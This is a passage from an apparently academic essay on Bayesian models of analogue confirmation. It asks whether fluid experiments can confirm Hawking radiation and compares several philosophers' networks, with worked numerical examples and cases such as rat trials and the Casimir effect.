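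"Significant" confirmation has no agreed threshold, so anyone who uses the term should choose one and calculate what it requires. If the threshold is a gain of 0.1, with x at 0.6 and a ratio of 1.64, one success reaches it only when the link strength is at least 0.9. With unlimited successes, a link strength of 0.25 is enough. If a shared reason would make the link strength 0.6, the chance of a shared reason must be at least 42% even with unlimited successes. A physicist who puts that chance at 20% can claim incremental confirmation but not significant confirmation, however many fluids give a success.

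In *Putting theory in its place*, Field (2021) separates the strength of a universality argument from its relevance to a particular domain. In the model, a strong argument with little relevance to black holes could raise the credence that short waves are harmless in fluids while leaving the link strength near zero. Linnemann and Wüthrich, who read Field as allowing for incremental confirmation, wonder why Field should not also allow for significant confirmation if the argument had enough empirical support. The formula permits this, because it does not cap the link strength below 1.

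### Reporting a range

A useful report of an analogue result can be short:

1. Define M, including its range of conditions, and give the credence in M before the experiment.
2. Give a range for α/β, based on the judgement of people who know the apparatus and its possible false positives.
3. Give separate ranges for x and for the link strength, with the reasons for each, and state whether the range for the link strength includes zero.
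4. Calculate the smallest and largest gains. For α/β and the link strength, the ends of the ranges are enough. For x, check the peak as well. If x runs from 0.2 to 0.7 in the worked example, both ends give gains of about 0.055, but the gain reaches 0.074 in between.
5. Vary each range on its own to show which one contributes most to the spread, and add the limit for many successes.

Suppose α/β is between 1.23 and 1.8, x is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the link strength is between 0.12 and 0.6. The gain from one success is then between 0.002 and 0.088.

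| Range varied, others as in the worked example | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| α/β from 1.23 to 1.8 | 0.029 | 0.078 |
| x from 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.022 | 0.074 |
| Link strength from 0.12 to 0.6 | 0.013 | 0.067 |
| All three together | 0.002 | 0.088 |

The limit for many successes is between 0.012 and 0.42. The link strength contributes most to the spread for one success, so a better argument about black holes would narrow the range more than a better measurement of phonons. If the range for the link strength also included zero, the smallest gain would be zero, and some of the inputs covered here would not give even incremental confirmation.

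## Choosing a different model of the analogy

The ranges above all come from one network. Someone who accepts every input can still calculate a different gain with another network, because the gain also depends on how the network connects evidence about the source to the target.

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter study this with a medical example. A new antiviral compound looks very promising, but physicians do not want to risk severe side effects in people, so they first give it to infected rats. If the rats recover, the physicians become more confident that people would too, since human and rat immune systems work alike in relevant respects. Here M is a hypothesis about the human immune system, A is the corresponding hypothesis about rats, X is the structure that the two immune systems share, and E is the rats' recovery.

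Unlike physicists who study black holes, the physicians could also test the target. To represent this, we can add a node D for direct evidence, which here is the recovery of people who take the compound:

**D ← M ← X → A → E**

D has two inputs of its own, d1 = P(D given M) and d0 = P(D given not-M).

### Three types of analogical inference

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter distinguish three inferences that people draw from such a source:

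- Type I goes from E to D. The rats' recovery makes it more probable that people would recover.
- Type II carries over a relation. If recovery is strong evidence for the hypothesis about rats, recovery in people would be equally strong evidence for the hypothesis about people.
- Type III goes from E to M. This is the inference that Dardashti and colleagues model.

The traditional literature on analogy covers the first two. Physicists once reasoned from sound to light in the first way. They noted that sound echoes and light reflects, and that sound has pitch and light has colour. Since sound travels through air, they wrongly inferred that light also travels through a medium, the ether. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson reasoned in the second way about abortion. A sick violinist's right to life does not give the violinist a claim to use someone else's kidneys, and Thomson argued that a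 fetus's right to life likewise gives it no claim to use its mother's body.

In the worked example, a type II inference applies the source test's error rates to the target test, so d1 = e1 = 0.9 and d0 = e0 = 0.1. With these values, E raises the credence in D from 0.628 to 0.681 (type I) and the credence in M from 0.66 to 0.727 (type III). If physicists could observe D, the credence in M would rise to 0.946, a gain of 0.286. They can therefore use a type II inference to estimate the value of a direct test, but they still have to carry out the test.

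### When the rats outweigh the people

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter think that type III inferences can give the wrong result. They offer a set of inputs for which indirect evidence confirms the hypothesis more than direct evidence does:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| x | 0.65 |
| m1 and a1 | 0.75 |
| m0 and a0 | 0.25 |
| e1 and e0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| d1 and d0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

The starting credence in M is 0.575. The rats' recovery raises the credence in X from 0.65 to 0.756. With a link strength of 0.5, that raises the credence in M by 0.053. People's recovery raises the credence in M to 0.31625/0.5075, or 0.623, a gain of only 0.048. They argue that the larger gain from the rats conflicts with scientific practice, since researchers normally treat a test on people as the better evidence about people.

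The inputs explain the result, though. Rats are three times as likely to recover if the hypothesis about them is true as if it is false, but people are only 1.2 times as likely. These figures would fit an illness from which 45% of people recover untreated, and a compound that raises this to only 55% if it works. If the human test had the same recovery probabilities as the rat test, 0.75 and 0.25, its gain would be 0.227.

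Indirect evidence cannot outweigh direct evidence in this network when the two tests have the same error rates. P(E given M) and P(E given not-M) are both weighted averages of e1 and e0, so their ratio cannot exceed e1/e0, the ratio for a direct test with the same error rates. The example therefore shows only that a good test on rats can outweigh a very poor test on people, which is not obviously wrong.

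### Updating in two steps

Their remedy is for people who want to accept only evidence from within the target system but cannot collect any. It uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence.

Ordinary Bayesian updating assumes that you become certain of the evidence. Suppose instead that you glimpse a resident of the smokers' town in poor light, and become 70% sure that their fingers are yellow. The probability that they smoke is 10/14 if the fingers are yellow and 10/86 if they are clean. Jeffrey conditionalization weights these two probabilities by your new credence in each colour:

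0.7 × 10/14 + 0.3 × 10/86 = 0.53

Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter apply the rule to D, which the researchers have not observed but now expect a little more than before.

1. Use the source result to revise the credence in the direct evidence. The new credence, P*(D), equals P(D given E).
2. Use that revised credence to update the hypothesis. The new credence in M is P(M given D) × P*(D) + P(M given not-D) × P*(not-D), with the two conditional probabilities as they were before the experiment.

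They count only the second step as confirmation, and it stays within the target system.

In the worked example, with d1 = 0.9 and d0 = 0.1, the first step raises the credence in D from 0.628 to 0.681. Before the experiment, P(M given D) is 0.946 and P(M given not-D) is 0.177. The second step gives a credence in M of 0.681 × 0.946 + 0.319 × 0.177 = 0.701, and the gain falls from 0.067 to 0.041.

A shorter formula shows where the reduction comes from:

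two-step gain = Δ × (d1 − d0) × [P(M given D) − P(M given not-D)]

The last two factors multiply to the square of the correlation between M and D, which is 0.61 here and can never be more than 1. This upper limit proves one of the paper's theorems, that the two-step gain is never larger than the ordinary one. In the paper's own example, the two factors multiply to just under 0.01, which reduces the gain from 0.053 to 0.0005.

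They also prove that the two-step gain from E never exceeds the gain from observing D, because observing D raises the credence in D to 1 and no result with rats can raise it further.

### Is the restriction justified?

The two-step figure is hard to defend as a credence. Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer only if the new information leaves P(M given D) and P(M given not-D) unchanged, a condition called rigidity. The glimpse of the fingers meets this condition because it bears on smoking only through their colour. The result with the source violates it because that result bears on M through X, not D. After E, P(M given D) should be 0.960 instead of 0.946, and P(M given not-D) should be 0.228 instead of 0.177. With those values, the second step gives the ordinary answer of 0.727. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter know this and deliberately keep the old values, because the new ones would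 let evidence from the source bear on M directly.

The two steps are also inconsistent. The credence in D rises to 0.681 only because the network has already raised the credence in M to 0.727. Someone whose credence in M was 0.701 should have a credence of 0.661 in D. So the two-step gain may measure one kind of support, but a person deciding what to believe or how to bet should use 0.727.

Applying the remedy to black holes raises a further difficulty. D would have to be an observation of Hawking radiation from a black hole. For a hole of the Sun's mass, no existing telescope would detect the radiation whether or not it was there, so d1 and d0 are equal and the two-step gain is zero. To avoid this, we can let D describe what some better detector would record. But the gain then depends on how good we imagine the detector to be:

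| d1 and d0 | Gain from observing D | Ordinary gain from E | Two-step gain from E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.340 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.159 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.0006 |

It is odd for the evidential value of laboratory phonons to depend on the error rate of an instrument nobody has built.

In support of the restriction, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter describe a patient, Jones, who can choose between two compounds. In tests on people, 80% recovered after taking compound A. Compound B cured 95% of rats, and physicians who carefully applied the Bayesian model calculated that 80% of people should recover with it. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter expect nearly everyone to prefer A, and suggest that this is because we hesitate to accept the rat study as evidence about people at all.

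Another explanation is that the 80% for B could be an average of two very different possibilities, such as a credence of 0.8 that it cures 95% of people and a credence of 0.2 that it cures only 20%. If the calculation is right and side effects are equally well understood, Jones has the same chance of recovery either way. But patients have reason to doubt the calculation, and a health service that gave B to thousands of people would be taking a much bigger risk than with A. This also explains why researchers test people after a success with rats. In the worked example, observing D after E would raise the credence in M from 0.727 to 0.960, so researchers have plenty of reason to look for D under the ordinary model.

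Another of Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter's examples comes from ALARM, a network for monitoring patients. Once the heart rate is known, evidence that a ventilation tube is kinked can affect the probability that the patient is having a severe allergic reaction. They hesitate to call this confirmation because the two hypotheses are so far apart in the network, but a doctor who ignored the connection would misjudge the patient.

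The restriction also depends on what counts as one system. Jones was not among the people who took compound A, so if each person is a separate system, the human trial is as inadmissible as the rat study. Both are admissible if mammals are one system. Drawing the boundary requires judging which differences matter to the outcome, which is the same judgement that goes into m1 and m0. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter do not commit to the restriction, and the reasons for adopting it look weak.

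### When more similarity means less confirmation

One would expect a result from rats to count for more the more rats resemble people. Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, tested whether the model of Dardashti and colleagues behaves this way by varying the believed degree of similarity between source and target. They found circumstances in which the degree of confirmation decreases as similarity increases.

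The worked example has this property if we measure similarity by x, the credence in the shared assumption X, because the gain shrinks to zero as x rises from 0.44 to 1. Physicians who were certain that rats and people share the relevant features would learn nothing about people from a trial on rats. In this network, the trial tests X. Someone already certain of X has only separate doubts about each species, and those doubts are independent in the network.

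Gebharter and Osimani developed an alternative model in which confirmation always rises and falls with believed similarity. They conclude that the two models capture different types of analogical inference.

The network that splits X into L, for laboratory systems, and B, for black holes, also behaves as expected if we measure similarity by the chance that a single reason settles both L and B, because the gain is proportional to that chance. "Similar" can therefore mean that a shared assumption is probably true, or that a single reason probably settles both L and B. People who say that rats are a good model for humans usually mean the second, and should not express it by raising x.

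Philosophers have also tried to build similarity into the theory of induction. Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogical reasoning*, take up an approach from Rudolf Carnap's late work, which modelled the meanings of predicates with "attribute spaces". In a colour space, for instance, orange lies closer to red than to green. This approach suits properties that people can compare on a common scale. It is much less clear what scale would measure the distance between a condensate and a black hole, because the relevant short-wavelength physics is unknown for the black hole.

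### Plates in a vacuum and plates in water

Beebe and Poellinger start from a different case, the Casimir effect. Two thin, uncharged metal plates facing each other in a vacuum, a very small distance d apart, attract each other with a force per unit area of π²ħc/(240d⁴). One explanation is that the vacuum contains fluctuating waves even at its lowest energy. Some wavelengths do not fit between the plates, so the waves outside press harder than those inside.

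In 2009 Denardo, Puda and Larraza built an analogue in water. They shook a bath up and down at 10 to 20 hertz to cover the surface with waves, and hung two parallel plastic plates so that they dipped into the water. The waves pushed the plates toward each other. Ships rolling side by side on a swell can be pushed together for the same reason.

The analogy has known gaps. For closely spaced plates, the force in the water does not depend on the distance between them, whereas the Casimir force falls steeply as the distance grows. Water also has viscosity and surface tension, which have no clear counterpart in the vacuum.

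Here physicists have already observed the effect in both systems, but they cannot observe its supposed cause in the vacuum. Beebe and Poellinger therefore want the water result to support an explanation of the target, whereas Dardashti and colleagues want a fluid experiment to support a prediction about it.

Suppose we draw a network in which the theory of the vacuum, T_Q, leads to a description of the fluctuating vacuum, B_Q, and fluid mechanics, T_F, leads to a description of the shaken bath, B_F. We can add an arrow from B_Q to B_F so that learning about the bath can change our credence in T_Q. If we point the arrow the other way, B_Q has two parents, T_Q and B_F, and learning about the bath doesn't change our credence in T_Q. The direction of the arrow would have to depend on which theory we are interested in, although each system resembles the other.

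Beebe and Poellinger replace the arrow with an undirected link. It matches each relevant property of one system with exactly one property of the other, so that a statement about the bath is true if and only if its translation about the vacuum is true. A "relevance filter" selects these properties and excludes others, such as viscosity. They then argue that the movement of the plates makes B_F more probable, B_F makes B_Q more probable, and B_Q makes T_Q more probable, so by transitivity the movement makes T_Q more probable.

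Support does not always pass along a chain like this, as the example of the academic philosophers showed. It does here if the link holds for everything that affects the plates, because B_Q then screens off the water experiment from T_Q. The argument fails if the plates moved for a reason the filter leaves out, such as surface tension, which can draw partly submerged plates together.

The larger problem is that the link rules out doubt about the analogy, because two statements that are true or false together must have the same credence. If we link M and A in the Hawking case and give both a starting credence of 0.66, a positive result with e1 = 0.9 and e0 = 0.1 raises the credence in M to 0.946. This gain of 0.286 equals the gain from an equally good test of a real black hole. Beebe and Poellinger intend the link for someone who has already granted the analogy, and they distinguish this from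 treating the discovery of an analogy as evidence. But in the Hawking case, the analogy itself is in dispute.

The Casimir case has the same weakness. Beebe and Poellinger think the water experiment supports explaining the attraction between the metal plates by vacuum fluctuations rather than by van der Waals forces between the plates' own atoms. But a physicist who understands water waves would expect the plastic plates to move together whichever explanation is right for the metal ones. Without a link between the two systems, the result is equally probable under both explanations and confirms neither. Many physicists also regard the two explanations as descriptions of the same force.

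The gains from these networks differ as much as those from quite different inputs:

| How the source bears on the target | Gain in M | When the network fits |
|---|---|---|
| M and A are true or false together | 0.286 | The analogy is already established |
| One shared assumption, X | 0.067 | A common factor is in doubt but clearly matters to both systems |
| Two steps, through D | 0.041 | One wants a measure of support through expected direct evidence |
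| L and B, with a 20% chance of a shared reason | 0.013 | The connection itself is in doubt |
| No common factor | 0 | Only the equations match |

The first row starts both credences at 0.66, and the third uses d1 = 0.9 and d0 = 0.1. Deciding which row applies requires an account of what makes an analogy good, because the arithmetic does not settle the choice.

### Material analogy

Nappo and Cangiotti take their model of the analogy from Hesse, who set three conditions for an analogy to support predictions. The known similarities must be material, they must be relevant to the predicted similarity, and no known difference may undermine the inference.

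Dardashti and colleagues thought the first condition too strict to cover a sonic black hole, but Nappo and Cangiotti interpret it more broadly. Hesse also discussed machines built to imitate a target, in which the relations between the parts matter rather than the material. On Nappo and Cangiotti's interpretation, a similarity is material if scientists can recognise it before drawing the analogy and without relying on its conclusion.

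Several similarities pass this test. Both systems have a stable surface that traps waves and a top speed for the waves, and in both something unknown or different happens at very short wavelengths. Physicists can accept these similarities without believing Hawking's calculation. The match between the two sets of equations is only formal, so Nappo and Cangiotti do not count it as a material similarity.

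To show relevance, they point out that Hawking's derivation does not specify how the radiation arises, so it leaves room for various mechanisms. They add a result of Unruh's from 2011 about amplifiers. An amplifier that strengthens a signal must, according to quantum theory, mix in some noise from a second input. If the output is g times the signal plus h times the second input, then

g² − h² = 1,

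and the noise looks like heat at a temperature T given by h²/g² = e^(−ħω/kT). These are the equations for n and p at a horizon, with n = h² and p = g². A horizon is in this sense an amplifier, and its ordinary classical behaviour fixes the quantum noise.

This connects the two systems, but it does not establish a thermal spectrum. For any g and h, some temperature fits the noise at a single frequency, but a thermal spectrum requires the same temperature at every frequency. If h²/g² is 0.5 at one frequency, for example, it has to be 0.25 at twice that frequency. Whether the ratio follows this pattern depends on how the amplification changes with frequency, which unknown physics at short wavelengths could affect.

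The third condition is the hardest to judge. Nappo and Cangiotti say physicists know of no critical difference between the two systems, and they rely on the calculations in which the radiation survives without dispersion. Since the relevant physics of black holes is unknown, the absence of a known difference is weak evidence that there is none. They accept that this support is limited, and that significant confirmation would need something like direct observation.

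Their Bayesian model, with its robustness assumption R, gives the same gain of 0.067 as the standard network if R replaces X and all the probabilities stay the same. The gain can also be larger, because the model allows E to support the prediction even when R is known to be true or false. If E adds 0.02 in both cases, the gain is 0.087. Material analogy therefore mainly changes the reasons one gives for the inputs.

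Nappo and Cangiotti also change the hypothesis. They consider the prediction that black holes radiate, whereas Dardashti and colleagues consider the adequacy of the whole semi-classical model. Nappo and Cangiotti assign the prediction a lower credence than the model because of the trans-Planckian problem, but they also say that the model entails the prediction. These claims are inconsistent, because a statement is never less probable than something that entails it. The lower credence makes sense only if an "adequate" model has to be right about how ordinary waves travel near a black hole, but not about the radiation.

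The two accounts also lead to different advice for physicists. Nappo and Cangiotti reject the recommendation to look for the effect in poorly understood media. They cite a 2022 proposal by Mertens and colleagues for an artificial horizon in a one-dimensional lattice, where nobody could recognise a thermal effect without knowing the lattice's properties well. This is a fair point about e0 and a1, which good knowledge of the medium improves, but it does not affect the narrower claim that a success is less informative when physicists are confident that the effect will occur whether or not X is true.

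### Ships, spectral lines and mice

Bartha's *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* sorts analogies by the role that a general rule plays in them. Its templates for this are "quasi-formal" because each shows an argument's structure but leaves experts to judge whether it applies.

In a strong analogy, scientists already know a rule that covers both systems. The engineer William Froude found in the nineteenth century that engineers can predict a full-sized ship's behaviour from a model if both have the same value of v/√(lg), where v is speed, l is hull length and g is gravitational acceleration. The resistance from waves and eddies is then proportional to the cube of the length. For example, a 4-metre model at 2 metres per second corresponds to a 100-metre ship at 10 metres per second. The ship is 25 times as long, so this resistance is 25³, or 15,625, times as great.

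A weak analogy works in the opposite direction, from similarities to a rule that might be true. Around 1870 the physicist George Stokes suggested that hydrogen emits light at certain frequencies for the same reason that a string vibrates at certain pitches. If so, the frequencies should be in simple ratios. In 1871 Johnstone Stoney found some frequencies that fitted, but their ratios involved 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected lines were missing. Such an argument can make a hypothesis worth testing. In Bayesian terms, it helps to set a prior credence but produces no credence gain.

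For an analogy of intermediate strength, which can confirm a little, scientists need to refine a broad rule that has independent support. Medical researchers do this with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which motor neurons die. People have a gene called SMN1 and up to four copies of a less effective backup, SMN2. Mice have only one such gene. They are healthy if either copy works and die before birth if neither does, so no mouse gets the disease naturally. Researchers therefore delete one copy and alter the other to resemble the human backup. The broad rule is that 99% of human genes have a counterpart in mice. The researchers refine it by engineering the source, the mouse, to match the human target in the gene relevant to the disease.

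Physicists can engineer a condensate too, but only to match what they know about black holes. They can copy how waves of ordinary length travel near a horizon, but not the short-wavelength physics, which would be the equivalent of SMN2. Bartha hopes general theory or astronomers' observations of black holes might still provide the broad rule.

According to the paper, analogies are also more promising when they predict a property than when they explain one. Archaeologists wondered about odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots from Peru. In 1971 Christopher Donnan reported that present-day potters in the region use such marks to tell their pots apart when they share a kiln. He offered this only as a possible explanation of the old marks, since others remained open. By the same standard, the Hawking case is a better candidate for confirmation than the Casimir case, because it is a prediction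 and the Casimir case is an explanation.

### Does anyone have to know why the analogy works?

The philosopher John Norton thinks that no general template can separate good analogies from bad ones, and that an analogical inference is good because of a particular fact about the two systems, the "fact of analogy". Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees about universal templates but objects that the account has limited scope, because scientists may reason by analogy when they have not identified such a fact, when they have no independent support for it, or when it is too vague to support an inference.

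Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replied that none of these cases is a problem for his account, which describes what justifies an inference, not how scientists find one. If there is no such fact, or it is too vague, the inference is a fallacy. If there is one, the inference is good even if the scientists cannot say what the fact is, just as people reason correctly without knowing the rules of logic.

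Norton and Bartha agree that the argument about hydrogen failed, but they give different reasons. Norton says it failed because the lines come from quantum jumps, not from anything like a vibrating string. Nobody could have known this before Niels Bohr's theory of 1913. Bartha says it failed because the ratios were not simple, which Stoney could see in 1871. Anyone judging an analogy today needs a criterion like Bartha's, since physicists do not know whether fluids and black holes share a fact of analogy.

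Norton's position still allows a calculation for people who do not know whether the two systems share a reason for X. They can discount the gain by the chance that the systems do, as in the split network. The discounted figure describes what these people should believe, but not how good the inference is, which for Norton depends only on the facts.

### Are analogue experiments a separate kind?

Much of this debate assumes that analogue experiments are a distinct method. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich made the same assumption in their 2019 critique, and defined analogue experiments as those whose target is inaccessible. Crowther has since rejected that definition. The definition rules out confirmation from the start, and it conflicts with the common belief that ordinary experiments can teach us about places we cannot reach. Crowther now argues that analogue experiments are not special, and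 that each is either a conventional experiment or a material analogy.

The division helps in choosing a network because the same experiment can fall on different sides of it for different targets. Steinhauer's result is conventional evidence about other condensates with sonic horizons, which obey the same microscopic theory. For those targets, it is reasonable to use a network in which the hypotheses about source and target are almost certainly both true or both false. For black holes, the result is at best a material analogy, so a network that treats the connection as uncertain fits better.

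Crowther still sees particular difficulties in using fluids to confirm Hawking radiation. Because black holes are inaccessible, physicists cannot check the similarities on which the inference depends, although evidence from fluids can still bear on black holes. Researchers who use mice can compare the mouse and human genomes to see where they differ, but nobody can yet compare the short-wavelength physics of a condensate with that of a black hole.
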